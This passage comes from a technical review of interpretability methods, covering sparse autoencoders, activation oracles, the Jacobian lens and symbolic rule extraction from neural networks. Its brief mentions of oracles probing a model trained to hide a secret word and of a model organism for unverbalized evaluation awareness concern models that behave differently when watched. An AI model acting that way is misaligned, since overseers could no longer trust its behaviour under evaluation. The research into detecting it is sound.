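Every active unit had a name with coverage above 0.96, but only 20 names passed the test on new pictures. "Dishcloth and toaster" had a coverage of 0.999, yet only 16% of the new pictures activated its unit. There are so many candidate classes that a search can nearly always find one that fits a given division of the photographs.

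Dalal and colleagues then tested the 20 surviving names on pictures they had held back. For 19 of them, pictures that matched the name activated the unit significantly more than other pictures. The exception was "building", with 81% for matching pictures and 73% for the others.

Some of these numbers contradict each other. For the crosswalk unit, 91% of the held-back crosswalk pictures reportedly reached an activation of at least 8.72, but their median activation is given as 4.13. The percentages may count any activation above zero, in which case the names passed a weaker test than the one described. The significance tests compare the activations directly, so this problem may not affect them.

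A unit that responds to crosswalks may still be a poor detector of them. In the final test, 43 of the 47 crosswalk pictures activated the unit, but so did about 193 of the 666 other pictures. Only about 18% of the pictures that activated it therefore came from the crosswalk search. Some of the others may have contained crosswalks, since they included roads and cars, but the unit's activation is still at best a hint, in the terms used here, that a crosswalk is present.

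The follow-up *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports that the approach has an advantage over earlier labelling methods. The approach still labels single units, so it would miss a feature that lies along a direction shared by many units. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this and note that even 64 units have about 2^64 possible combinations, too many to search one by one.

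### Learning a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without being told what they should mean. It assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features from a much larger set, as superposition allows. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which for an activation h is:

- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)
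- decoder: ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec
- loss: the average of |h − ĥ|² + λ·Σ z_i

The encoder turns the activation into z, a long list of non-negative numbers, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the activation. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the active entries, which encourages the autoencoder to use few of them. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries.

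The three overlapping directions at 120 degrees make a small dictionary. If the encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no constants, and only f1 is active, then z = (1, 0, 0). The decoder rebuilds the activation exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1. If f1 and f2 are both active, z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The rebuilt activation has the right direction but half the length, which gives an error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.35. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average loss over many activations. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens of text to train dictionaries with 73,728 entries for a layer of 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

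The autoencoder does not name its entries, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate an entry most and ask a language model to explain what they have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test of the explanation. The tester marks some words in a passage, and a language model given only the marked passage and the explanation judges whether those words activated the entry. A good score means the explanation predicts where the entry is active.

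The explanation of an entry can still be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found an entry that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another entry, labelled as mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the entry did not respond to the French phrase. It seems to have represented the English phrase more than the kind of room.

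### A game with known rules

It is hard to judge a dictionary when nobody knows which features the network has. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the experimenter does know the relevant concepts. An agent sees a board of nine objects that differ in shape, colour and position, and puts them one at a time into four buckets. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. In this study, published in July 2026, the rule was always one of two:

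| Shape | Bucket under R1 | Bucket under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent was a six-layer transformer that received only the board and the results of earlier moves. The two rules give different answers for every shape, so a move that is correct under one is wrong under the other, and its result shows which rule applies. In the games that Tan and colleagues show, the agent starts as if R2 applied and switches to R1 if its first move fails.

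After training the agent, the researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to its activations at the points where it chose its moves. They added a term to the autoencoder's loss that favoured sets of features that predicted the agent's preferences among moves. The autoencoder therefore needed no human labels, but the extra term pushed it towards features that affect behaviour.

They scored it on eight concepts, the four shapes and four buckets the agent could choose. For each concept, they selected the dictionary entries with a precision of at least 0.8, meaning the concept was present in at least 80% of the decisions that activated the entry. They then measured recall, the share of decisions with the concept that activated at least one selected entry. Average recall was 0.785 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets.

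Perfect recall by a group of entries is limited evidence, because the group can be imprecise even when each entry is precise. Suppose three entries are all active in the same 80 correct cases, and each is also active in a different set of 20 wrong cases. Each entry has a precision of 80%, but when at least one is active, the concept is present in only 80 of 140 cases, or 57%. Tan and colleagues report a group precision of 0.722 for shapes and 0.513 for buckets. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the entries are informative but far from reliable. It is also unsurprising to find the bucket in these activations, since they were recorded as the agent was choosing it as its next output.

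The eight scored concepts do not include which rule applies, and the evidence for that comes from single dictionary entries. One is active when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1 at the start of a game, a move that succeeds about half the time, as a test of R2 should. Another is active when the agent correctly puts a square into bucket 2, as R1 requires. Each entry matches one line of the table, and together they are good evidence that the dictionary contains features for steps in the agent's strategy. But a feature for "R1 applies" would have to be active for all four shapes. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this two-rule setting and describe their evidence from whole games as qualitative.

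### Readable entries from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for a dictionary depend on the network having learned anything. They fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, explanations of the dictionary entries scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained networks. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

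The entries from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. This would explain both results, because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations. An entry can therefore detect that word, and a language model can easily describe the entry, unless the word has a different embedding each time.

Heap and colleagues also show why sparse structure can persist in a network with random weights. If an input is a sum of a few features, x = D·z, where the columns of D are the features' directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives W·x = (W·D)·z, so the same few features are active along different directions. This argument covers only the linear part of a layer, but their small simulations suggest that random non-linear layers may preserve or even increase the sparsity. A dictionary may therefore recover structure that was already present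 in the text.

Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may find learned features in trained networks. In later layers of trained models, the autoencoder's entries responded to a wider range of tokens, which may indicate more abstract features. This did not happen in random models. The gap in explanation scores between trained and random models was also larger for small models, and other researchers found clear differences between the two in one-layer language models and chess models. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are. The Game of Hidden Rules may be similar to chess, so the result from random networks does not directly undermine Tan and colleagues' findings. Fitting the same autoencoder to an untrained agent would be a simple way to test them.

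Korznikov and colleagues used trained networks and made the autoencoder partly random. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) These versions nearly matched normal autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

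The third version is less random than it sounds. An entry that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and that may be enough to make the entry useful. In the other two versions, the fixed part cannot move toward a feature in this way.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best found 43%, mainly the common ones. When all features were equally common, the best type found 99.9% of them, while another found only 3 of the 3,200 and still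 accounted for about 67% of the variation. An analyst who knew only how well each autoencoder reconstructed the activations would have had little reason to prefer the one that found the true features.

### Do dictionaries help with real tasks?

If dictionary entries correspond to the network's own features, probes that use them might work better than probes on raw activations, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected up to 128 entries whose average activations differed most between the two answers, then fitted a linear probe to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including an ordinary linear probe.

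Researchers imitated an analyst with several tools by choosing the best method for each task on validation data, then measuring its performance on test data. Adding dictionary probes to the available methods did not improve average performance when data was plentiful, when examples were few or when classes were unequal. Dictionary probes also did no better than ordinary linear probes when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

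Kantamneni and colleagues examined why Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage for dictionary probes in 2024. Bricken's group used a single task and combined information from every token in a passage. When Kantamneni's group let dictionary probes do the same, they won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a suitable way to combine tokens. Most of the apparent gain had come from comparing probes that used the whole passage with probes that used only its end.

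A more promising case involved a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One dictionary entry conflicted with many of the labels, and many of the sentences it picked out were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample. On those sentences, the entry matched the vote better than an ordinary probe did. But the entry and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the entry must have done worse on the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that the probe could also identify mislabelled sentences.

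Another group reported in 2025 that dictionary probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related tasks, although its ordinary probes read only a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues grant that dictionary probes might improve with further work, and that even a dictionary of the network's true features might give probes only a small advantage. They also note that an ordinary probe gives one direction for a whole task, while a dictionary can divide it into parts that an analyst can inspect.

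When an analyst already has labels, a dictionary seems to add little to a simple probe. It is mainly attractive because it might suggest features nobody had thought to label, but analysts also have the least to check it against in those cases.

### From activations to words

Some newer methods replace the dictionary with a language model trained to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) names these models and extends earlier work that handled narrower questions. The oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. The analyst records activations from the original model, inserts them into the oracle at reserved places in its prompt, and asks a question in ordinary language.

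To train an oracle, researchers need activations paired with questions whose answers they know. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one mixture of training examples. In 37.5% of them, the oracle answered a question about the user, and in another 37.5% it predicted the surrounding text from the activations. In most of the rest, it predicted the model's response. Surrounding text is convenient because nobody has to label it.

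The worry about probes is more serious for an oracle, because it is a large language model that can reason and guess. In one test in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at without stating. The oracle had not been trained on activations from specially trained models of this kind. But if the activations contain the hints, the oracle might infer the word from them, even if the activations do not represent the word itself. To check this, one could give the same hints to the model as it was before the special training and ask the oracle about its activations. If the oracle still named the word, its success would be little evidence of what the special training had added.

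The wording of the question can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model "believed" it was in an evaluation or in real use. It took activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model and asked the question with the two options in both orders. If an oracle is biased towards whichever option comes last, averaging the two results cancels the bias.

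*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. It also describes another group's remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. This removes some invented answers, but an oracle can make the same wrong guess every time.

An oracle can also fail to report a feature that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the oracle being able to put it into words, and studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts after further training. An analyst can detect this failure by fitting an ordinary probe to the same activations. If the probe finds the concept and passes its control tests, the concept is there and the oracle has missed it.

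In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens, a method that reads activations without training a second model to give answers. According to a summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. The log-odds of words are exactly linear in the activation only in the last layer, so the average slopes are an approximation in earlier layers.

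Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the representations it finds to the small part of human mental activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness, but the method's value for reading features does not depend on it. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that these representations lie in a band of intermediate layers, where features are often easiest to read with other methods.

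Because the lens uses effects on the output, its readings are more closely connected to the model's behaviour than an oracle's answers are. But averaging can hide effects that depend on context. If a direction raises the score of the word "bank" by 2 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, although it changes the score in every context.

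## Turning a layer into symbolic rules

A complete list of the features in a layer would not show how the network combines them. Researchers use rule extraction to try to describe those combinations. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for translating trained models into symbolic form, which it defines as any language that both people and computers can interpret. These methods usually produce if–then rules, whose conditions may refer to the network's inputs, its hidden units or concepts that people have named.

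### A network that began as rules

Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, pointed out that almost every extraction method assumes that training does not significantly shift what the units mean and that each unit is always either on (close to 1) or off (close to 0). If both assumptions are true, every unit after the inputs works like a true-or-false statement, and extracting its rule means finding out when the statement is true.

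Towell and Shavlik wrote existing beliefs about a problem as rules and built a network with units for the rules' conditions and conclusions, so the units had meanings before training. The assumption about meaning would be odd for a network with random starting weights, since its units mean nothing at that stage. Towell and Shavlik chose the weights so that the network at first gave exactly the same answers as the rules. Then they added weak connections, trained the network on examples and extracted a revised set of rules.

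The simplest way to extract a unit's rule is to try every subset of its incoming connections and keep those whose weights add up to more than the threshold. Seven connections have 128 subsets, and each further connection doubles the number. Towell and Shavlik looked instead for M-of-N rules, which fire when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Such a rule joins its conditions with "and" when M equals N, and with "or" when M is 1.

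They illustrate the method with a unit Z that has a threshold of 10.9 and seven inputs. Three of the inputs, A, C and F, have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. The method has six steps:

1. Group connections with similar weights.
2. Give every connection its group's average weight, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit fires.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
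5. Write the unit as a rule with weights: fire if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Remove the weights where possible, which leaves "2 of A, C, F".

Step 3 removes the four light connections because they can't change whether the sum reaches the threshold. With one heavy input on, the sum is 6.1, and turning on all four light inputs raises it only to 10.5, which is too low. With two heavy inputs on, the sum is 12.2, which is enough without the light inputs. A fifth light input would have made the group matter, because 6.1 + 5.5 is 11.6. In less clear cases, Towell and Shavlik went through the training examples and dropped any group that no example needed for a correct answer.

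The rule also depends on the inputs being fully on or off. If A and C are both at 0.85 and everything else is at 0, the sum is 10.37 and Z stays off, although two of the three conditions seem to hold. Raising one light input to 0.85 brings the sum to 11.3 and makes Z fire, so an input that the rule leaves out changes the output.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA problems. One was finding promoters, where the copying of a gene begins, and the other was finding splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it discards. The initial rules were right for 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. On new examples, the extracted M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the trained networks and significantly more accurate than rules from the subset search. In earlier tests the M-of-N rules had been more accurate than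 the networks, but they lost that advantage when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the learning of chance patterns in the training examples. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes some of those patterns.

For promoters, a short list of rules replaced a network with 3,000 connections. The network had learned to ignore many of the initial rules. Where the initial rules required a match at every position in a stretch of DNA, the new ones allowed some mismatches. One rule requires two of three particular bases and none of another three. However, four of the eight rules for the two intermediate features still contain weights and thresholds, so they are closer to simplified units than to symbolic rules.

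Towell and Shavlik warned that randomly configured networks violate their assumptions, and training now usually starts from random weights. Their results are good evidence that training can revise rules someone has built into a network and that an analyst can read the revised rules, but they are not evidence that rules form in a network that began without any.

### Opening the network or querying it

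*Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) describes the usual classification of extraction methods. Decompositional methods use the network's internal parts, such as units and weights. Pedagogical methods explain the outputs in terms of the inputs without looking inside the network. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

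In a simple pedagogical method, the analyst runs inputs through the network, records its outputs and trains a decision tree to predict them. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether x1 is above 0.5, and each path from the first test to a prediction is a rule.

In *From MLPs to Logic*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained a network on each of two medical datasets, extracted rules with a decision tree, and then kept the rules that contributed most to the predictions.

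| | Network's accuracy | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94% | 14 rules, 89% | 4 rules, 92% |
| Diabetes | 77% | 31 rules, 72% | 8 rules, 73% |

The selected rules are only two percentage points less accurate than the network for breast cancer and four for diabetes. There are few rules, but they are long, with an average of six conditions each for breast cancer and 7.5 for diabetes. The whole breast cancer dataset has 569 cases, so the two-point difference is at most about eleven patients.

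These numbers compare the rules' answers with the correct ones. Alsowail and colleagues also define fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network agree, but they don't report it. Dropping three of the fourteen breast cancer rules raised accuracy to 92%, but if the network gets some of the newly correct cases wrong, the change reduced agreement between the rules and the network on those cases. Alsowail and colleagues also rebuild the selected rules as a new network whose predictions always match the rules, but the original network's predictions may still differ.

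Pedagogical extraction also cannot test whether hidden layers contain rules. It builds the tree only from the network's inputs and outputs, so two networks with the same outputs yield the same tree, however much their hidden layers differ.

### Chaining rules through several layers

Most early decompositional methods could handle only one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), extended one of them to deeper networks by working backwards from the output:

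1. Train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer. Its rules contain tests such as "h2 is above 0.5".
2. For each test, train another tree to predict from the layer before whether the test will succeed.
3. Repeat until the tests refer to the inputs.
4. Merge the rules by replacing each test with the rules that describe it, and delete impossible combinations such as "x1 is below 0.1 and above 0.2".

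Merging can produce a huge number of rules. Suppose a rule has three tests, and each test can be replaced by any of four rules that have two tests each. Choosing one replacement for each test gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with six tests each. Going back another layer in the same way turns each of those into 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, for a total of 262,144. Deleting impossible and redundant combinations helps, but 65 of the 141 runs that Zilke's group report still ended early, usually because they ran out of memory. For a network that recognised handwritten digits from 784 pixels, only 4 of 21 runs finished.

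Errors can also accumulate along a chain of trees, because each tree only approximates the layer it describes. If a chain has four trees that are each right on 95% of inputs, and their errors are independent, all four are right on only about 81% of inputs. Some errors may cancel, so the chain's final output can be right more often than that.

Zilke and colleagues also found good evidence that looking inside a network can help. They built a network by hand to compute exclusive-or for eight inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are 1. They gave DeepRED 150 of the 256 possible inputs, and its rules matched the network perfectly, even on inputs it had not seen. A decision tree trained on the network's answers did no better than chance on unseen inputs. The network's layers divide the problem into small parts, so DeepRED needs only enough examples to cover the combinations that matter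 within each part.

The resulting rule set, however, had 1,024 terms. A flat list of rules has no term for "odd", so it needs one rule for each of the 128 inputs with an odd number of 1s, and each rule must check all eight inputs. Seven two-input exclusive-ors arranged in three stages compute the same function with 28 terms in total, but merging the layers destroyed this shorter description. *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks' Latent Space* (2023) describes EDICT, a method that instead uses a hierarchy of decision trees to find concepts in the hidden layers. The paper reports faster extraction and more interpretable rules than earlier decompositional methods, with competitive fidelity.

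*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which avoids the chain by fitting a separate set of rules from each hidden layer directly to the network's answer. It then fits new rules that predict from the inputs when the whole "if" part of each rule holds. If four input rules describe that part, the original rule becomes four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE's running time therefore grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

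They compared ECLAIRE with a decision tree trained only on the network's answers. The table gives each method's fidelity and average number of rules.

| Task | Tree trained on answers | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with eight irrelevant inputs | 53.0%, 1 rule | 91.4%, 87 rules |
| Breast cancer subtype | 93.0%, 22 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
| Breast tumour tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules |
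| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

ECLAIRE does much better on exclusive-or, where a decision tree has trouble getting started because neither relevant input predicts the answer alone. On the four medical and physics tasks, it gains between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of fidelity but needs two to ten times as many rules. On letters it does worse, although a version that also fits rules directly to the inputs reached 64.7% with 1,842 rules. For tumour tissue, one class covers 91.3% of the samples, so always naming that class would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which are right 88.9% of the time. (ECLAIRE's AUC is 0.774 and the tree's is 0.725.)

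Four rules, one for each combination of high and low values, would describe the exclusive-or task exactly, but ECLAIRE needed 87 to reach its fidelity. A version of DeepRED needed about 9,150 on average and reached only 88.1%.

ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to find better rules, but its final rules go straight from inputs to answers. They don't describe how one layer produces the next, which was part of the aim of decompositional extraction.

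### Rules for one layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) study each layer separately. They use the network itself to compute a layer's inputs, then look for M-of-N rules that predict the layer's units from those inputs. Errors in describing one layer therefore don't carry over to the next.

Real activations are rarely on or off, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez have to choose a threshold for each unit. They use information gain, which measures how much less uncertain we are about a label once we know which side of the threshold the activation is on. If two labels are equally common, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a threshold splits the examples into two halves, one with 90% of its examples under the first label and the other with 90% under the second, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53. For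 each hidden unit, they choose the threshold that gives the largest gain about the network's final answer. They then choose a threshold for each of that unit's inputs that gives the largest gain about whether the hidden unit is above its own threshold.

They measure a rule R by its error and its complexity. If R(x) is the rule's answer for input x, N(x) is what the network's unit does, both written as 0 or 1, and I is the set of test inputs, the error is

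E(R) = (1/|I|) · Σ |R(x) − N(x)|

This is one minus the rule's fidelity to the unit. Complexity depends on the length of the rule when someone writes out all its alternatives. "2 of A, C, F" becomes "A and C, or A and F, or C and F", which has six terms. In general, there are M·binom(N, M) terms, where binom(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M things from N. To get a score between 0 and 1, they take logarithms and divide by the largest value possible with n available inputs:

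C(R) = log(M·binom(N, M)) / log(k·binom(n, k)), with k = (n + 1)/2 rounded up

The search then looks for the rule with the smallest loss:

L(R) = E(R) + β·C(R)

A larger β favours simpler rules. Towell and Shavlik's example has seven inputs, so k is 4 and the longest rule has 4 × 35 = 140 terms. The full rule, "2 of A, C, F", has a complexity of log 6 / log 140, or 0.36, and an error of 0. The single condition "A" has a complexity of 0. If all combinations of inputs are equally common, it agrees with the unit three times in four, so its error is 0.25. The full rule scores better than the single condition only when β is below about 0.69.

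To stay manageable, the search orders a unit's inputs by the size of their weights, reversing the condition for any input with a negative weight, and considers only rules that use the first N inputs in that order. The number of candidate rules then grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially, but the search can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated. In a small network for rating cars, a more exhaustive method described the first layer with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the faster search at similar complexity. Both scored above 98% on the second layer.

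They applied the search to networks for recognising images. Each network has two convolutional layers, which look for the same local patterns all over the image, then a dense layer, where every unit receives input from the whole layer before, and a final layer that scores the possible labels. The final layer was easy to describe in three networks trained on labelled images:

| Images | Without a complexity penalty | With β = 0.1 |
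|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 100% accuracy, 0.03 complexity | 99.9% accuracy, 0.024 complexity |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.6% accuracy, 0.7 complexity | 98.7% accuracy, 0.06 complexity |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% accuracy, 0.28 complexity | 98.8% accuracy, 0.06 complexity |

The final layer of the MNIST network has 128 inputs, so a complexity of 0.06 corresponds to a rule such as "3 of 9". At 0.7, a rule would have more than 10²⁷ terms when written out. Giving up less than one percentage point of accuracy therefore makes the rules much simpler. But some of the accuracy may be easy to get, since the output unit for any one digit should be inactive for about nine images in ten.

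The dense layer just below was much harder to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of its inputs each matter too little to be included in a rule, but have a considerable effect together. This resembles Smolensky's soft constraints. The first two layers were easier to describe, especially in a network whose units used the tanh function, which pushes large values towards −1 or 1. Such units are closer to the 1991 assumption that everything is either on or off.

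Training can also change which layer has simple rules. A third digit network had the same layout, but its first three layers were first trained as an autoencoder, to reconstruct images without labels. The final layer then learned to classify the digits. The dense layer was easier to describe than in the other two networks, but no rule of any complexity described the final layer accurately. One possible reason is that the dense layer never had to produce features suited to telling digits apart, so the final layer had to combine many of them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave the cause open. Despite this result, their abstract counts autoencoders among the successes.

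The failures are hard to interpret because the search considers only single units. The dense layer in these networks is linear, so an engineer could mix its units and undo the mixing in the final layer's weights without changing any answer. This might completely change the rules about individual units, so the layer may still have simple rules about directions even if the search finds none for single units.

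### Giving the conditions a meaning

An analyst learns little from a short rule about hidden units if nobody knows what the units represent. Ngan and her colleagues had this problem with a network that classified faces as male or female. They counted each pattern detector in the last convolutional layer as on if its total activation exceeded its average over the training images, and off otherwise. A decision tree then produced rules with at most three conditions. One rule classifies a face as female if detector LC is on and detectors QE and DD are off.

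The letters are arbitrary labels. To interpret them, Ngan and colleagues combined each detector's activations for the ten images that activated it most, producing a map of the parts of the face it responds to. Knowing the location is a useful start, but we still don't know which property of the eyes or mouth the detector represents.

The network was right on 93.0% of images, the rules were right on 87.3%, and the two agreed on 91.1%. Since there are only two labels, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right on 7.3% of images and the rules alone on 1.6%. Ngan and colleagues had trained this network to use a few rarely active detectors for each class, which makes the detectors easier to interpret. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, go further and retrain a finished network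 to make its rules easier to extract. Both approaches may be useful, but they weaken the evidence that ordinary training produces readable rules.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, choose the concepts before looking for rules. They call a network f concept-decomposable if two functions approximate it well in sequence:

f(x) ≈ q(p(x))

Here p turns an input into a list of concept values, such as "red head", and q turns that list into the network's answer. To find p, they label the concepts for a small set of inputs and fit a predictor for each concept at every layer. For each concept, they keep the predictor from the layer with the lowest error, so "shape" may come from one layer and "size" from another. To find q, they run p on the training data and fit a decision tree or a linear classifier to predict the network's answers from the resulting concept values.

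The first test used simple black-and-white images of shapes. One network had learned to identify the shape, and another had learned to identify the combination of shape and size. With concept labels for only 100 images, the extracted models agreed with these networks 100% and 99.3% of the time, respectively. An earlier method that reads all the concepts from one layer scored 24.5% and 38.3%. The predictors recovered the concepts needed for each task well and the others poorly, which suggests that the networks had kept mainly the information relevant to their tasks.

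This is good evidence that the layers contain readable concepts, but weaker evidence about rules. In the shape task, the correct answer is the shape. The network was 100% accurate, so any extracted model that reads the shape correctly and outputs it must agree with the network, however the network reaches its answer.

The method did less well on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The network was 82.7% accurate, and the extracted model agreed with it on 74.4% of images. Small errors in many concepts can add up. If each concept were right 99% of the time, with independent errors, all 112 would be right for only 32% of images. In the experiment, a quarter of the test images had at least four wrong concepts.

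Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network relies on information outside these concepts. Their main evidence is that a concept bottleneck model, which had to identify birds through the same concepts, was only 75.7% accurate, well below the original network. A linear classifier given the concepts' true values reached 96.4%, so the concepts are informative enough, and the difficulty is in reading them from the photographs. The conclusion seems reasonable, though the other information might also consist of simple features missing from the list of 112.

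### From fidelity to understanding

Researchers usually judge extracted rules by fidelity and by size, meaning the number of rules and conditions. Size is only a rough guide to whether anyone can understand them. The eight-input exclusive-or takes 1,024 terms in one notation but only a few words in English. A short rule can also be hard to understand. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found a "5 of 13" rule for one unit in the first layer of the clothing network. It fits on one line but covers 1,287 ways of choosing five conditions, each of which is a threshold on the brightness of a pixel. We can't tell from the rule what the unit detects. The unit also provides little information about the network's answer, with an information gain of only 0.015.

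Rules can also have high fidelity to a network and still describe it poorly. Espinosa Zarlenga's group examined which inputs the rules for exclusive-or used. A large share of the rules from the two chained methods depended on the eight irrelevant inputs, yet those methods' rules matched the network 88% of the time. The network was 96.6% accurate, so it cannot have depended on those inputs very often. The group reports that ECLAIRE's rules seldom used the irrelevant inputs.

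Fidelity is an average over the inputs the analyst chooses to test, and it may not hold for others. In a preliminary experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images of digits to fool their network, then replaced its final layer with their most complex rules. The original network got all 1,000 wrong and the version with rules got 376 right, so the two disagreed on at least 376 images, although rules for this layer had matched its units 99.6% of the time on ordinary images. The rules might be a useful defence against such attacks, but they cannot explain why the network fails on those 376 images.

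An analyst could find a rule with perfect fidelity on every possible input and still not know how the network computes its answer, as the differently wired exclusive-or networks showed. "2 of A, C, F" describes Z perfectly, but it would also describe a network with a separate hidden unit for each pair of conditions. To establish tacit knowledge of the rule, the analyst therefore needs to intervene on the network as well as measure fidelity.

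The rule also omits facts about Z that would matter if the network changed. With one heavy input and all four light inputs on, the sum is 10.5, just below the threshold of 10.9. If further training lowered the threshold to 10.4, Z would fire in that case, and the four light inputs, which the rule leaves out, would begin to affect the output. An analyst who had kept only "2 of A, C, F" could not have predicted this, even though the rule was right about every combination of inputs before the change.

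## Whether the network uses what was found

A probe can read a feature from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on that feature, and a rule can match all of a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. Both problems come from confusing whether a network has formed a feature with whether it uses that feature. A network has formed a feature if an analyst can decode it from a layer's activations, and it uses the feature if its later computation depends on it. For example, the extra hidden unit that copied x1 but fed into nothing forms a feature that the network does not use.

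*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that probes had found in a language model and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. How well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

### Removal, steering and swapping

Researchers test whether the network uses a feature by changing an activation partway through a run and letting the network continue. They can remove the feature, add more of it (steering), or replace its value with the value from another input (swapping).

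If a feature lies along a direction w of length 1, removing it means subtracting the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)·w

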